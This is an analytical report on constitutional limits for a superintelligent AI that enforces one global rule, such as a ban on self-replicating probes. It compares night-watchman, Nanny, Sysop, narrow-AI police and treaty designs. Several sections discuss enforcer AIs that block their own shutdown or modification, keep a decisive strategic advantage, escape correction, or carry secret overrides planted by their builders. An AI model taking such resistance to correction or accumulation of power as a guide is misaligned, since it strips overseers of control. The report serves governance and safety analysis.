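# Constitutional limits on a powerful AI that enforces one global rule

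## The problem of an AI strong enough to enforce a rule on everyone

Several writers on the future of AI have proposed that a very capable AI enforce a single rule across all of civilization and leave everything else alone. The rule might forbid wars of conquest, engineered pandemics, or the seizure of other star systems. The AI is usually a superintelligence (ASI), meaning an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. This report calls an AI with this job an *enforcer*, and the text that sets out its rule and powers the *mandate*.

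No AI can currently enforce a rule on everyone. The design question is what rules, institutions and machinery could keep such an AI within its mandate, given that it must be strong enough to make everyone else obey. Political theorists have asked a similar question about governments for centuries, but their problem is easier because governments consist of people.

This problem is less remote than it was. By late 2026 the leading AI systems work as agents, alone or in teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. In October an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science, as Lance Fortnow recounted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). None of these systems could enforce a rule on everyone. But when the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report that same month,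 it judged the risk of catastrophe from the company's models to be low. Its main reason was the models' limited abilities, much more than safeguards or training, and that reason weakens as models get stronger.

Some researchers respond by trying to postpone superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, contains a draft treaty for doing so. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* uses a scenario to recommend that the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Others ask what a superintelligence should do once somebody knows how to build one that reliably pursues its makers' intended aims. One answer is that it should act as the enforcer of a single global rule.

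### The probe ban

One possible rule would ban launching a self-replicating probe out of the solar system without a licence. Such a probe is a spacecraft that travels to another star, mines what it finds there, builds copies of itself and sends them on. Nobody can build one today. But if every probe built two copies, the fortieth generation would contain about a trillion probes (2^40), more than the number of stars in the Milky Way, so whoever launched first might claim most of what is available.

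*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, an essay by an AI alignment researcher, compares such a claim to an imaginary treaty of 1700 that gives Canada to the other powers and the rest of the galaxy to England. The signatories could not have spoken for later generations and would have had no idea what they were giving away. A second worry is waste. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), the published proposal closest to the probe ban, describes a race in which competitors use up the resources of whole stars to push their probes slightly closer to the speed of light.

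Enforcing the ban takes four steps, and each demands more power than the wording of the rule suggests.

The enforcer must detect a probe while somebody is still building it, because a pursuer that sets out after the launch may never catch a craft moving at nearly the speed of light. Forethought concludes that enforcement across interstellar distances has to come before the violation, and finds it plausible that the AI would need to monitor every large industrial facility in a star system. Whether it must also monitor smaller facilities depends on how small a workshop can build a probe, which nobody yet knows.

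The enforcer must then judge whether what it has found breaks the rule. A mining robot that prints its own spare parts may or may not count as a self-replicating probe. A ship may hold a licence for one star and carry enough fuel to reach another. The enforcer also has to act before the launch, so it must judge plans, which are easier to misread than actions.

Once the AI judges that a launch is illegal, it must stop it, if necessary against the will of a state with its own advanced AI. The night-watchman essay describes an AI that first issues a warning and, if that fails, destroys the weapons without injuring people. To enforce the probe ban, the AI might similarly disable the launcher. The hard part is stopping every illegal launch. Suppose the AI stops 99.9% of them and each attempt is independent. Over a thousand attempts, the chance that at least one probe escapes is 1 − 0.999^1000,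 or about 63%, and one self-copying probe is enough to defeat the ban. Forethought therefore asks for 100% reliability, and concedes that nobody can achieve it today.

Finally, the enforcer must prevent its own removal. Anyone who wants to launch a probe and expects the enforcer to interfere has a reason to switch it off first or build an AI that can beat it. Forethought would therefore have its AI keep a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power that no rival or coalition could resist it. In the night-watchman essay, the AI would block any attempt to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures the founding parties had agreed on in advance. It would also prevent or audit the creation of comparable AIs, so enforcing a rule about spacecraft would give it power over AI development everywhere.

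### Too strong to resist, too strong to correct

The fourth step shows the central difficulty, which is that an enforcer must be too strong for any violator to resist and may therefore be too strong for anyone to correct. Would-be colonizers trying to disable it and a lawful assembly trying to retire it are attempting the same physical act. They differ only in whether they followed the required procedure, and the enforcer may be the one that decides whether they did.

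The problem predates AI. *Federalist 51* (1788), an essay defending the proposed US Constitution, says the great difficulty in framing a government is that one must first enable it to control the governed and then "oblige it to controul itself". Weingast's *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* argues that markets thrive only where the state is credibly unable to confiscate what it protects. *Federalist 51* names dependence on the people as the primary control on government. A human ruler needs soldiers, tax collectors and clerks, who can refuse to obey, but an AI that runs its own sensors and machines might not need anyone's cooperation.

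In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) examines how much ordinary oversight depends on overseers being roughly as capable as those they oversee. A central bank is independent and knows more about money than the legislature does, yet legislators can see whether inflation is on target, summon the bank's officials and replace them. One of these checks can weaken without weakening the others. But if the overseen party is vastly more capable than its overseers, all the checks weaken together, because each relies on the overseers' ability to evaluate that party's work for themselves. A legal right to override the enforcer is then worth little, because exercising it may have no effect.

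Researchers call an AI *corrigible* if it cooperates with correction, including shutdown, even when it has incentives to resist. Rost describes a corrigible superintelligence as one that accepts constraints it could overcome, and he sees three ways this might come about. The AI might value accepting the constraints, but that restates the problem of giving an AI the right aims. Its architecture might make escape impossible however clever it is, but nobody has demonstrated such an architecture for a superintelligence. Or it might lack the ability to escape, which contradicts the assumption that it is superintelligent. He leaves open a further possibility, that a capable enough AI would decide on its own to accept correction because it governs better when people trust it. That would be welcome, but it would be unwise to design a world order on the assumption that it will happen.

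The option that Rost sets aside as contradictory is worth reconsidering when the AI enforces only one rule. Suppose, crudely, that strength is one quantity. Let *v* be the strength of the strongest coalition that would try to break the probe ban, *c* the strength of everyone entitled to correct the enforcer, and *e* the strength of the enforcer. The arrangement works if *v* < *e* < *c*, which is not contradictory. If a few companies want to launch probes and the rest of humanity supports the ban, *c* is much larger than *v*, and the enforcer's strength could fall between them.

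The gap closes if half the world's powers come to want probes of their own, because *v* then approaches *c*. The enforcer's own duties also narrow the gap. Blocking every comparable AI keeps *c* low, and the night-watchman essay also calls for its AI to improve itself continually, which raises *e*. An enforcer could therefore start out correctable and become uncorrectable without breaking any rule.

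Even if the AI can be corrected, somebody has to hold the power to correct it. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that AI enforcement may give unprecedented legal power to the people who control the AI, whether companies that enforce selectively for commercial advantage or authoritarian governments that use it against dissent. A workable design has to fall somewhere between an enforcer that obeys one government's every instruction, which makes it that government's weapon, and one that obeys nobody, which cannot be corrected if its makers chose a bad rule.

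### A singleton with a small job

A world in which one party has this much power is usually called a singleton, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Its powers include the ability to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and the ability to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

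The concept of a singleton is broader than world government. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine. It may contain many different independent agents with their own goals. Bostrom mentions a superintelligence that people would hardly notice from day to day because it would only maintain certain background conditions, such as security. This closely resembles an AI that enforces one global rule. He also cautions against assuming that every singleton would micromanage or try to expand its powers, as large human bureaucracies tend to.

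Bostrom argues that singletons can be good, bad or neutral, but that all of them can solve global coordination problems, such as a space colonization race that burns up resources that might have served everyone. His chief worry is that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilization goes bad with it. A badly run state loses ground to its competitors, its people emigrate, and neighbouring states offer examples of a different way to live. Nothing lies outside a singleton, so none of these remedies is available. Bostrom adds that a singleton with good enough surveillance and security technology might be perpetually stable.

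The enforcer of the probe ban would need the first of the powers Bostrom attributes to a singleton, because of the fourth step. Its mandate would give it only part of the second, since it covers one kind of territorial claim and no taxes. But an AI able to stop any state from launching a probe could probably stop that state from doing many other things, and the mandate would do little to reduce that ability. Under Bostrom's definition, a government that rules all of Earth is not a singleton if independent space colonies are within reach. A single successful violation could therefore end the enforcer's supremacy as well as break its rule, which gives it a constant reason to treat every doubtful case as an emergency.

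The night-watchman state is the model for a powerful enforcer with a narrow job. It is a minimal government that protects people from violence, theft and breach of contract, keeps its monopoly on force, and does nothing else. The philosopher Robert Nozick popularized the idea, and the AI proposals use the name for an enforcer limited to basic security.

### Tools, oracles, genies and sovereigns

An AI could help uphold the probe ban without being an enforcer. The usual terms for the options come from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). A *tool AI* informs or assists human decision-makers and pursues no goals of its own. An *oracle* only answers questions. A *genie* carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A *sovereign AI* has an open-ended mandate to act in the world without waiting for orders.

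For the ban, an oracle might tell inspectors which asteroid mine looks suspicious, while a genie would disable the launcher when an official told it to. The enforcer acts unprompted, as a sovereign does, but unlike more ambitious sovereigns it has only one rule to act on. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the book, notes that the line between genies and sovereigns is fine and that each type could more or less emulate the others. It proposes sorting them by how far the AI acts on a set of preferences and how much say humans keep in what it does. Giving humans more say slows the AI down. If a probe can leave within minutes of discovery, a genie that waits for a committee will be too late to stop it, so its owners will be tempted to give it standing orders, which would make it nearly a sovereign.

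### Constitutions and model constitutions

States use constitutions to bind a power they cannot do without. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constitutionalism* defines a constitution, in the minimal sense, as a set of norms that create and structure the power of government and may define its limits. Even an absolute monarch has a constitution in this sense. The entry's example is Rex, whose constitution has a single rule granting him unlimited power. Constitutionalism proper requires significant limits, which the entry illustrates with Regina, who has all of Rex's powers except that she may not legislate on religion.

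The exception means little if Regina can abolish it whenever she likes. Most theorists therefore also require *entrenchment*, meaning that those whose power the constitution limits must not be free to change the limits at will. If Regina needs the votes of two thirds of her subjects to lift the restriction, it starts to look like a real limit. Most modern constitutions also divide power, so that one body makes a law and another decides whether it was permissible. A constitution for an enforcer would thus have to establish the office, confine it to the probe ban, give some decisions to others, and set an amendment process that the enforcer does not control.

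AI companies already publish documents called constitutions, but the shared name is misleading. A *model constitution* sets out how a company's AI model should behave. Anthropic trains its Claude models on one, and OpenAI's Model Spec serves a similar purpose. Frazier (2026), in *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism*, defends the term because these texts, like other constitutions, are meant to steer a complex and unpredictable entity through conflicts between values. He also points out that the companies write them in private and enforce them without outside oversight.

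*The Code Is Not the Law* (Klaassen and Schroeder, 2026) treats that second point as decisive, because Anthropic alone drafts, applies and revises its document, whereas a state assigns different people to write, enforce and interpret its laws. Alan Rozenshtein, writing in Lawfare, is more generous. He calls the text "a constitution of sorts" because it ranks Anthropic above the businesses that deploy Claude and those businesses above end users, and he notes that the company partly means the word in the sense of what *constitutes* the model. Both readings are partly right. The ranking allocates authority, which satisfies the encyclopedia's minimal sense, but the document is not entrenched against its author. Anthropic can change it at will, as if Regina were free to restore her own powers over religion.

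The document does, however, instruct Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even when Anthropic asks. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) credits the company for this but observes that the text does not cover every model, since Anthropic has confirmed that those it supplies to the US military would not necessarily be trained on the same constitution. A company that can rewrite its rules, or exempt a model from them, has not bound itself by them. If an enforcer's mandate were a document of this kind, whoever had the right to edit it would also hold the enforcer's power.

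## The proposed designs, from AI tools to a sovereign AI

The proposals for a global enforcer differ most in how many decisions they leave to the machine. They range from the most cautious, in which human officials decide everything and computers only help them watch, to the boldest, in which a superintelligence manages all the matter within human reach. Most of the designs are meant to stop war or dangerous AI, but asking how each would enforce the probe ban shows its weak points.

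*Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) sorts earlier proposals into local solutions, which make one AI safe, and global solutions, which ensure that no AI anywhere is dangerous. Global solutions are harder because a laboratory that makes its own system safe does not make anyone else's safe. The paper divides them into four groups: nobody builds advanced AI, the first superintelligence prevents all others, many AIs keep one another in check, or humans become part of the AI themselves. The groups differ in how many AIs exist in the end, but they leave open how much authority any AI has. A single dominant AI, for example, could be a very good surveillance program run by a government or a machine that takes orders from nobody.

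### A treaty that humans run

The November 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives AI no authority. It prohibits anyone from developing superintelligence. Since nobody can tell in advance which systems would be superintelligent, the draft limits computation instead. It bans training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be housed in a facility that inspectors can monitor.

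An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, governs the arrangement by consensus. Beneath it, a technical body tracks chips, verifies how their owners use them and proposes changes to the limits. Either Council member can veto the technical body's decisions. The body's director-general can change a limit at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The equipment includes cameras, power meters and possibly circuits that would let the Council switch chips off remotely, but it does not determine whether somebody has broken the rule.

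A similar treaty could uphold the probe ban by controlling whichever part of a probe is hardest to make. Chip control is plausible because AI chips are expensive, specialized and made in a handful of factories. Nobody knows whether a self-replicating probe would depend on anything so scarce. The treaty's delays would also be a problem. A state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it, then another 24 hours to open the site once the Council orders an inspection. Those delays may be tolerable for a training run that lasts months, but a finished probe could leave before the first deadline.

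The consensus rule creates a larger gap. An inspection needs the consent of every Council member, so the United States and China can each block inspections of their own laboratories. Scher and colleagues compensate by having both countries verify compliance independently with their own intelligence services, and by requiring the technical body to share everything it learns with them. They also concede that no agreement can stop a state from taking whatever action it thinks necessary to protect its security. The treaty therefore relies on mutual deterrence between its two strongest members and can be enforced only against other states.

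The draft acknowledges problems with its own proposal. The political will does not exist, and an authoritarian government could abuse centralized chips, monitored training runs and lists of researchers. The draft argues that the present course is worse, because it might leave superintelligence in the hands of between one and ten people. The limits would also become less effective over time. By the estimate the draft uses, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year, so after five years a training run 243 times smaller would be enough (3^5 = 243). The draft therefore also proposes banning research into better algorithms and chips, which would restrict what people may study even without an AI in charge.

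### Narrow AI as a police force

In *Narrow AI Nanny* (about 2018), Turchin starts from the contradiction that humanity needs powerful AI to prevent the creation of dangerous AI. He proposes resolving it with *narrow AI*, software that outperforms people at limited tasks, such as breaking codes or finding patterns in large databases, but has no general intelligence. A global police force would use it to stop anyone from building an unauthorized superintelligence and to guard against other global risks, such as biological and nuclear weapons.

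The plan has four steps. First, the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower gains a decisive advantage through narrow AI and knows it has one. The superpower then uses that advantage to take over the world. Next, it sets up global surveillance, with monitoring software in every research centre capable of advanced AI work. Finally, it bans such work or lets it advance slowly along some safe path.

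The first step requires a government to know how large its lead is, as well as to have one, because a government that overestimates its lead could start a world war. Turchin's example is the Allied code-breaking machines of the Second World War. Their operators could infer that the Axis had nothing comparable, since it would otherwise have switched to harder codes. He thinks any such advantage may last no more than a year.

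To help enforce the probe ban, police software might link orders for reactor parts to the movements of a few engineers and flag a workshop in the asteroid belt. Officers would then decide whether to raid it. This design gives the AI hardly any authority of its own but gives its owners more than any government has ever had.

Turchin presents the plan as what a hypothetical rational agent would do, not as something he recommends, and writes that there is nothing good about it. He warns that the resulting government could become totalitarian, or fall to corrupt officials who use its instruments for private profit. Overcentralized surveillance often fails to watch the people at its own centre, who have the most power to abuse it. He would much prefer a United Nations committee on global risks, but he thinks one is unlikely without a visible scare, such as a dangerous pandemic, and adds that it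 would need AI police anyway.

One of Turchin's premises has also weakened: when he wrote, narrow AI was advancing and general AI lagged behind, but the strongest systems of 2026 are general-purpose. A government that wanted the best police software now would probably start from a general model, and would then face the control problems he hoped to avoid.

In their joint paper, Turchin and colleagues describe four levels of guardian. The lowest is a surveillance network with little intelligence. The next is a large AI, built by an international project, that relies more on stored knowledge than on reasoning. The third is a network of narrow AIs that act as police, and the highest is a superintelligence. They hope for a system strong enough to control research but weak enough for people to control, which is the condition *v* < *e* < *c* from the previous section. They also suggest that a guardian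 made of opaque neural networks could not easily improve itself. This offers little protection, since nobody can fully read today's networks either, and companies keep replacing them with better ones.

Their most serious objection concerns the time before the enforcer exists. If the United States built an AI to stop China from building one, using it could be an act of war, and even a known plan to build it might provoke a pre-emptive nuclear strike. This objection counts against any enforcer that one country builds alone, but there is at least a reply to it if the design begins with an agreement between the powers.

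### Night watchmen

The night-watchman proposals let the AI act on its own but try to give it very little to do. David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad, outlined a "night watchman singleton" in August 2022. Its only job would be to guarantee a baseline of security to its citizens, who might include AIs as well as humans. He meant it for the period after the most acute danger from AI has passed. Everybody could then have their own AI, because the watchman would keep those AIs from going to war.

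Dalrymple expected the watchman to need a credible threat of force, and he wrote its aim as a formula that penalizes violations of any citizen's boundaries. The drawback, as he saw it, is that one failure of the watchman could be fatal for everyone. By 2023 he was also describing a more cautious approach that would use very strong AI much more like a tool. People would keep it contained and take from it only plans for bounded tasks that they could verify as safe.

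*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025, presents nearly the same idea, developed independently. It is a plan for an emergency in which the United States, China and perhaps others are racing to superintelligence while conflict between them escalates. They expect to go from humans making most decisions to superintelligence within a year or two. The plan also assumes that researchers have more or less worked out how to make an AI pursue the aims they intend. The powers then stop racing and build one AI together to keep the peace.

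The AI's first duty is to prevent invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism, while national police forces still handle one-off murders. It observes the world as unobtrusively as it can, restrains rival superintelligences and protects its own integrity. It also blocks premature claims to space, a duty that would cover the probe ban, and other kinds of lock-in, such as a dictatorship that AI makes permanent. Its last duty is to prevent underhanded negotiation. The essay's example is an American threat to draw pictures of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal.

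This last duty fits the night-watchman label badly. Most bargaining involves some pressure, and an AI that decides which pressure is unfair is refereeing diplomacy. A reader made a similar complaint in the comments and added that most nations would not want to give up such tactics. Another reader doubted that training could produce a pure watchman. In experiments, narrow training has changed a model's character broadly, which suggests that the watchman would have many values besides the ones in its job description, and the signatories would know this when they chose it.

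The author claims three properties for the design. First, all the major powers could accept it. They would negotiate its duties, as the American states negotiated a constitution despite their quarrels over the slave trade and representation. They would then watch the training closely enough to be sure nobody had planted a back door. Second, it would protect humanity in the short run, because it would be by far the most capable AI. Third, it would lock in almost nothing, because it keeps the peace and leaves the allocation of the universe to later, wiser people. The author admits that trust may be only partial, and that China might sign only in return for an exception for Taiwan.

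The second property follows almost directly from the assumptions. The first and third are in tension, as another commenter pointed out. War is currently the last resort behind every negotiation between states. If the watchman prevents war, its rules determine what happens when talks fail, and each side's bargaining position depends on that outcome. On Earth, the default could be existing borders and property. Unclaimed space has no such default, so the powers might refuse to sign until they had agreed on one. The probe ban shows how hard it is to choose a neutral default. Requiring everyone's consent for any launch would cost the country with the best rockets its lead, while allowing launches after fifty years of failed talks would let that country get its way by stalling.

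Forethought's August 2026 proposal would send superintelligent watchmen to other stars. It develops a suggestion in the space supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* that every colonizing probe might have to carry one. The proposal's universal code forbids violating property rights, destroying the universe and creating suffering on an astronomical scale. Destroying the universe may be possible, because physicists cannot rule out false vacuum decay, which would destroy everything inside a bubble expanding at the speed of light.

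Each colony would need its own AI because of the distances involved. If an aggressor conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might learn of it millions of years later and would have little reason to go and punish anyone. Each AI would therefore dominate its own star system and let no probe leave without another copy of the AI on board. Carrying an enforcer would thus become the condition for a licence under the probe ban. The rule about self-replicating machines would then depend on a self-replicating enforcer, and every copy would carry any flaw in the original.

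Forethought also lists optional duties, such as enforcing agreements. Suppose Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy each agree to spend resources on something the other values. If Andy cheats, Earl may keep his side of the bargain for two million years before he finds out. Watchmen at both ends could verify and enforce the deal. They might also collect taxes for public goods. These services could be very valuable, but an AI that enforces contracts and levies taxes would be doing much of what an ordinary government does.

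The proposal assumes that people decide on the code only after long reflection, preferably when technology has matured enough to show which dangers are real. The code could block moral progress if it is too broad, and would leave gaps for rogue actors if it is too minimal. Extensive surveillance would make the future worse for people who value privacy. Forethought suggests that the watchmen could switch themselves off once galaxies have drifted out of contact. Forethought's support depends on strong guarantees that the AI would enforce the narrow code and nothing else, and it would probably oppose the scheme without them. Nobody can give such a guarantee for any existing AI, so the case for a watchman remains conditional for now.

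### A nanny and an operating system

The older designs gave the AI much more to do. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, wanted a machine that would hold off the Singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence, until humanity understood how to make it turn out well. He sketched the following components:

- general intelligence somewhat above the human level, perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes;
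- connections to powerful surveillance systems around the world, online and physical;
- control of a massive number of robots, with links to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automated systems of homes and buildings;
- an explicit set of goals, and a mechanism that selects whatever actions it calculates will best achieve them;
- strong inhibitions against changing those goals, against rapidly changing its own intelligence, and against actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them in advance;
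- a mandate to hand the world over to a smarter AI after at most 200 years;
- a mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of food, water, housing, computers and similar goods;
- a mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to do all this;
- a mandate to stay open to thoughtful suggestions that it is misinterpreting its goals.

Only the mandate to prevent threatening technologies resembles a single global rule, and it serves the other goals. The Nanny might well enforce the probe ban unasked, since a distant colony could build something the Nanny couldn't control. The welfare goals would also involve it in medicine, farming and housing. The Nanny itself applies the safeguards that look democratic. It predicts what a majority would oppose and judges whether its critics are thoughtful, without anyone voting.

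Goertzel bases the case for a Nanny on five premises: people cannot halt technological progress; progress lets small groups do more damage with fewer resources; humans are becoming less able to monitor that progress; a very long restriction on new technology would be undesirable; and building a Nanny is significantly easier than building an AI that would reliably bring about a good Singularity.

Most of the dispute is about this last premise. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Nanny AI* reports Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's objection that a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a fully friendly superintelligence. Goertzel had already considered a stronger version of this argument and found it implausible. He thought the really hard problem was how an AI could keep its goals intact while radically rewriting itself, and the Nanny would not rewrite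 itself in that way.

An AI that leaves its own design alone avoids the problem of preserving its goals through self-modification, but it still needs the right goals to begin with, and phrases such as "involuntary death" and "a strong majority of humans" leave plenty of room for error. A mandate with one narrow rule would have fewer such phrases, so Goertzel's premise is more plausible for a probe-ban enforcer than for his own Nanny. The 2025 night watchman has a narrower mandate than the Nanny, but it has to keep improving itself so that other AIs can safely grow stronger, which brings back the goal-preservation problem that Goertzel wanted to avoid.

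Goertzel acknowledges that the Nanny might misinterpret even its instruction to be open-minded. Somebody might also notice a fatal flaw shortly after the launch, to which he responds "Oops." Its builders might secretly programme it to obey them. He answers that they would have a reason not to, because rivals who suspected it might capture and torture them for the password, and that an open, international and democratic project would reduce the risk. He calls the idea odious in the way that government is odious, and asks for a realistic alternative that is less odious. The 2012 journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a Nanny that would prevent the Singularity permanently.

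Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) describes a Sysop (short for "system operator") with even wider authority. The Sysop would be a superintelligence that served as a kind of operating system for all the matter within human reach. People could do as they liked, except that the Sysop would refuse to carry out anything that violated somebody else's rights, much as a computer denies one user access to another's files. It would not need to chase an illegal probe, because the launcher would not work.

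The Sysop's rule is short, and perhaps no harder to state than the night watchman's, but the Sysop has a wider reach because it judges every intended action before the action can take effect. Yudkowsky offered the Sysop as a guess at what a well-designed superintelligence might choose to become, not as a specification for programmers. He later regarded the work as out of date.

### Trusting the operators or trusting the machine

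In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the risks of oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools. An oracle is the easiest to confine, because it only needs a channel for its answers, and people can check those answers by putting the same question to several oracles. But whoever controls the channel might gain a decisive strategic advantage, and the oracle offers little protection if they ask foolish questions. A genie has the same weaknesses and is harder to confine because it must act, though it might show its owner a preview of the result first. A sovereign must act freely in the world, so it cannot be confined and its makers have to get it right the first time. But its operators cannot hijack it once it is running, and a good design could protect people from their own foolish orders.

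Bostrom doubts that AI tools are safe just because they have no goals. A sufficiently powerful search for solutions may find a plan that meets the stated criteria in a disastrous way. Turchin and colleagues add the writer Gwern Branwen's argument that tools tend to turn into agents because agents are more efficient.

If a human agency used AI tools to enforce the ban on self-replicating probes, it could also use the sensors that find hidden launchers to find its critics, and its directors could license their own probes while grounding everyone else's. If a sovereign AI enforced the ban and its makers had defined "self-replicating" too broadly, it would dismantle all factories that make parts for their own machines, and its makers could not stop it.

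Which risk is worse depends partly on how long the arrangement lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the operators of a tool have a 1% chance each year of turning it against everyone else, while a sovereign has a 20% chance of containing a serious flaw that nobody can fix. Over ten years the chance of abuse is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%, so the tool is safer. Over the 200 years of Goertzel's Nanny, the chance of abuse rises to about 87%. The two risks are equal after roughly 22 years.

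So a short mandate favours tools and a long one favours a sovereign, provided that the sovereign's risk comes all at once. If the sovereign keeps rewriting itself, each version brings a new risk, and its advantage over long periods may disappear. The calculation also treats the two failures as equally bad. A dictator with excellent AI tools still grows old and has to arrange a succession, which gives opponents an opportunity that a flawed sovereign might never give them.

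A sovereign AI does not remove the danger from its operators either. They cannot hijack it after launch, but its builders can corrupt it beforehand, as in Goertzel's case of the secret override. The danger moves from the agency's daily work to the few months in which the builders write and train the system. That may be an improvement, because inspectors can concentrate on a few months more easily than on two centuries. But it helps only if they can tell whether the system has been corrupted, and the 2025 essay's first property depends on the same ability.

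Some designs fall between these two extremes. Turchin and colleagues report that the researcher Daniel Dewey distinguishes a proactive AI, which stops others from creating rivals, from a reactive one, which only limits the harm those rivals could do. The AI's authority can also vary from one step of enforcement to the next. It may have to disable a launcher immediately, without asking anyone, but humans could then take weeks to decide whether to destroy the launcher, repair it or compensate its owner. The AI could therefore act as a sovereign for a few minutes and as a tool for the rest of the case. It is harder to know whether humans could still make it give the launcher back.

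The table lists the designs roughly in order of how much the AI itself decides.

| Design | Rule | Who decides | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | No superintelligence | The United States and China, by consensus | Either of them, by withholding consent |
| Narrow AI police (Turchin) | No unauthorized superintelligence, and no other global catastrophe | The state that owns the system | That state, or a rival strong enough to defeat it |
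| Night-watchman singleton (Dalrymple) | Baseline security for every citizen | The AI | Left open |
| Night-watchman ASI (2025 essay) | No invasions, mass killing, rival superintelligences or premature claims to space | The AI, with a separate process for unclear cases | The major powers, by consensus |
| Nightwatchman on every probe (Forethought) | No violating property rights, destroying the universe or creating astronomical suffering | A copy of the AI in each star system | Nobody in the colony; legitimate authorities can update its policies |
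| AI Nanny (Goertzel) | No technology that threatens its work, plus broad welfare goals | The AI | Nobody, until it cedes control within 200 years |
| Sysop (Yudkowsky) | No violating anyone else's rights | The AI, for every physical action | Nobody, once it is running |

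## What could justify enforcement against people who never agreed

Several of these designs begin with an agreement between governments, usually those of the United States and China. The agreement gives its signatories a reason to accept the enforcer, but not everyone bound by the rule is a signatory. A mining cooperative in the asteroid belt might want to send a probe to another star, though its members signed nothing and belong to no signatory state. Most of the people the probe ban would bind do not exist yet.

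Nozick faced the same difficulty with ordinary government. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he tried to answer the individualist anarchist's objection that every state forces protection on people who never asked for it and makes them pay for it. He described how a night-watchman state could arise without anyone violating another person's rights. His argument is a good test for an AI that enforces only one rule, because he wanted to justify a monopoly on force and very little else.

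### Nozick's route to a minimal state

Nozick starts from John Locke's state of nature, in which there is no government and everyone may defend their own rights, punish violators and collect compensation. But people are bad judges in their own cases. They overestimate the harm done to them, punish too harshly and start feuds that nobody can end. The weak cannot enforce their rights. So people band together for protection, and businesses soon begin to sell it.

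Suppose the clients of two such agencies quarrel, and the agencies disagree about who is right. If they fight and one always wins, the loser's clients leave it. If each wins near its own headquarters, people move or switch agencies until each territory has only one. If the two are evenly matched, they eventually stop fighting and submit their disagreements to a common court. In every case, nearly everybody in a territory ends up under one system. This happens because the value of protection, unlike that of groceries, depends on how strong other people's protectors are.

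The dominant agency is not yet a state, because a few independents still enforce their own rights and the agency protects only its clients. But it may stop independents from punishing its clients by unreliable methods, such as consulting tea leaves. This is not a special right, since anyone may resist an unreliable procedure, and Nozick insists that a group has only the rights its members transfer to it. But only the dominant agency is strong enough to act on its own judgment of which procedures are reliable, which Nozick calls a de facto monopoly.

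The ban leaves the independents defenceless against the agency's clients, although some independents might never have punished anyone wrongly. Under Nozick's *principle of compensation*, people who forbid a risky activity to make themselves safer must compensate those whom the ban disadvantages. His example is a ban on driving by epileptics. A particular epileptic might drive for a lifetime without hurting anyone, and being unable to drive is a serious disadvantage in a society built around cars. Everyone else should therefore cover the difference between the cost of taxis and the cost of running a car. They owe nothing to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on strangers, because that is not a normal part of anyone's life.

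The cheapest way to compensate the independents is to protect them. The agency therefore comes to protect everyone in its territory, including people who cannot pay the full price, which makes it a minimal state.

### How an enforcer could have arisen

Nozick's agency wins its customers one at a time. Turchin's AI police come after a world takeover, and the night watchmen come after a treaty among states, whose right to speak for their citizens is part of what Nozick was trying to establish. The anarchist Murray Rothbard mocked Nozick's account in the title of a chapter that Mises Daily reprints, *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*. Showing that a state could have arisen justly doesn't show that it did. Nozick thought such stories teach us something even when they are false, but this one would show the miners only that some enforcer could be legitimate, which would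 do little to justify their own enforcer if it began with a conquest.

Still, an enforcer could become dominant in a way that would satisfy Nozick. Suppose companies sell AI security, and the best system attracts nearly all the customers because second-best security is worth little. Nozick would accept the resulting dominance until the enforcer began to prevent other people from building comparable AIs.

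Nozick concludes that a dominant agency may not forbid people to join a competitor that could one day overtake it. He starts from war, where he thinks a country may strike first at a neighbour that is about to attack, but not at one that is merely growing stronger. Probability doesn't fully explain the difference. If the neighbour were spinning a roulette wheel with a 2.5% chance of inflicting the damage of a war, the country could act in self-defence, because the wheel can do that harm without any further decision. It could not do so if the neighbour were rearming and had a 2.5% chance of attacking later, because the neighbour would still have to decide to do wrong.

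The enforcer's two tasks fall on different sides of this distinction. A self-replicating probe is like the roulette wheel, because once launched it copies itself without anyone making a further decision. A rival AI is usually like the rearming neighbour, since its owners may want it only for defence. If they cannot control it, though, it is like the roulette wheel too. By Nozick's standard, then, the enforcer could stop the miners' probe but would have to let a well-controlled rival develop, so the ban might be legitimate even if the supremacy needed to enforce it was not.

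He says something similar about legitimacy in general. A restaurant is entitled to serve the customers who walk in, but they don't owe it their business. Likewise, a dominant agency may be entitled to use its power without being entitled to keep it.

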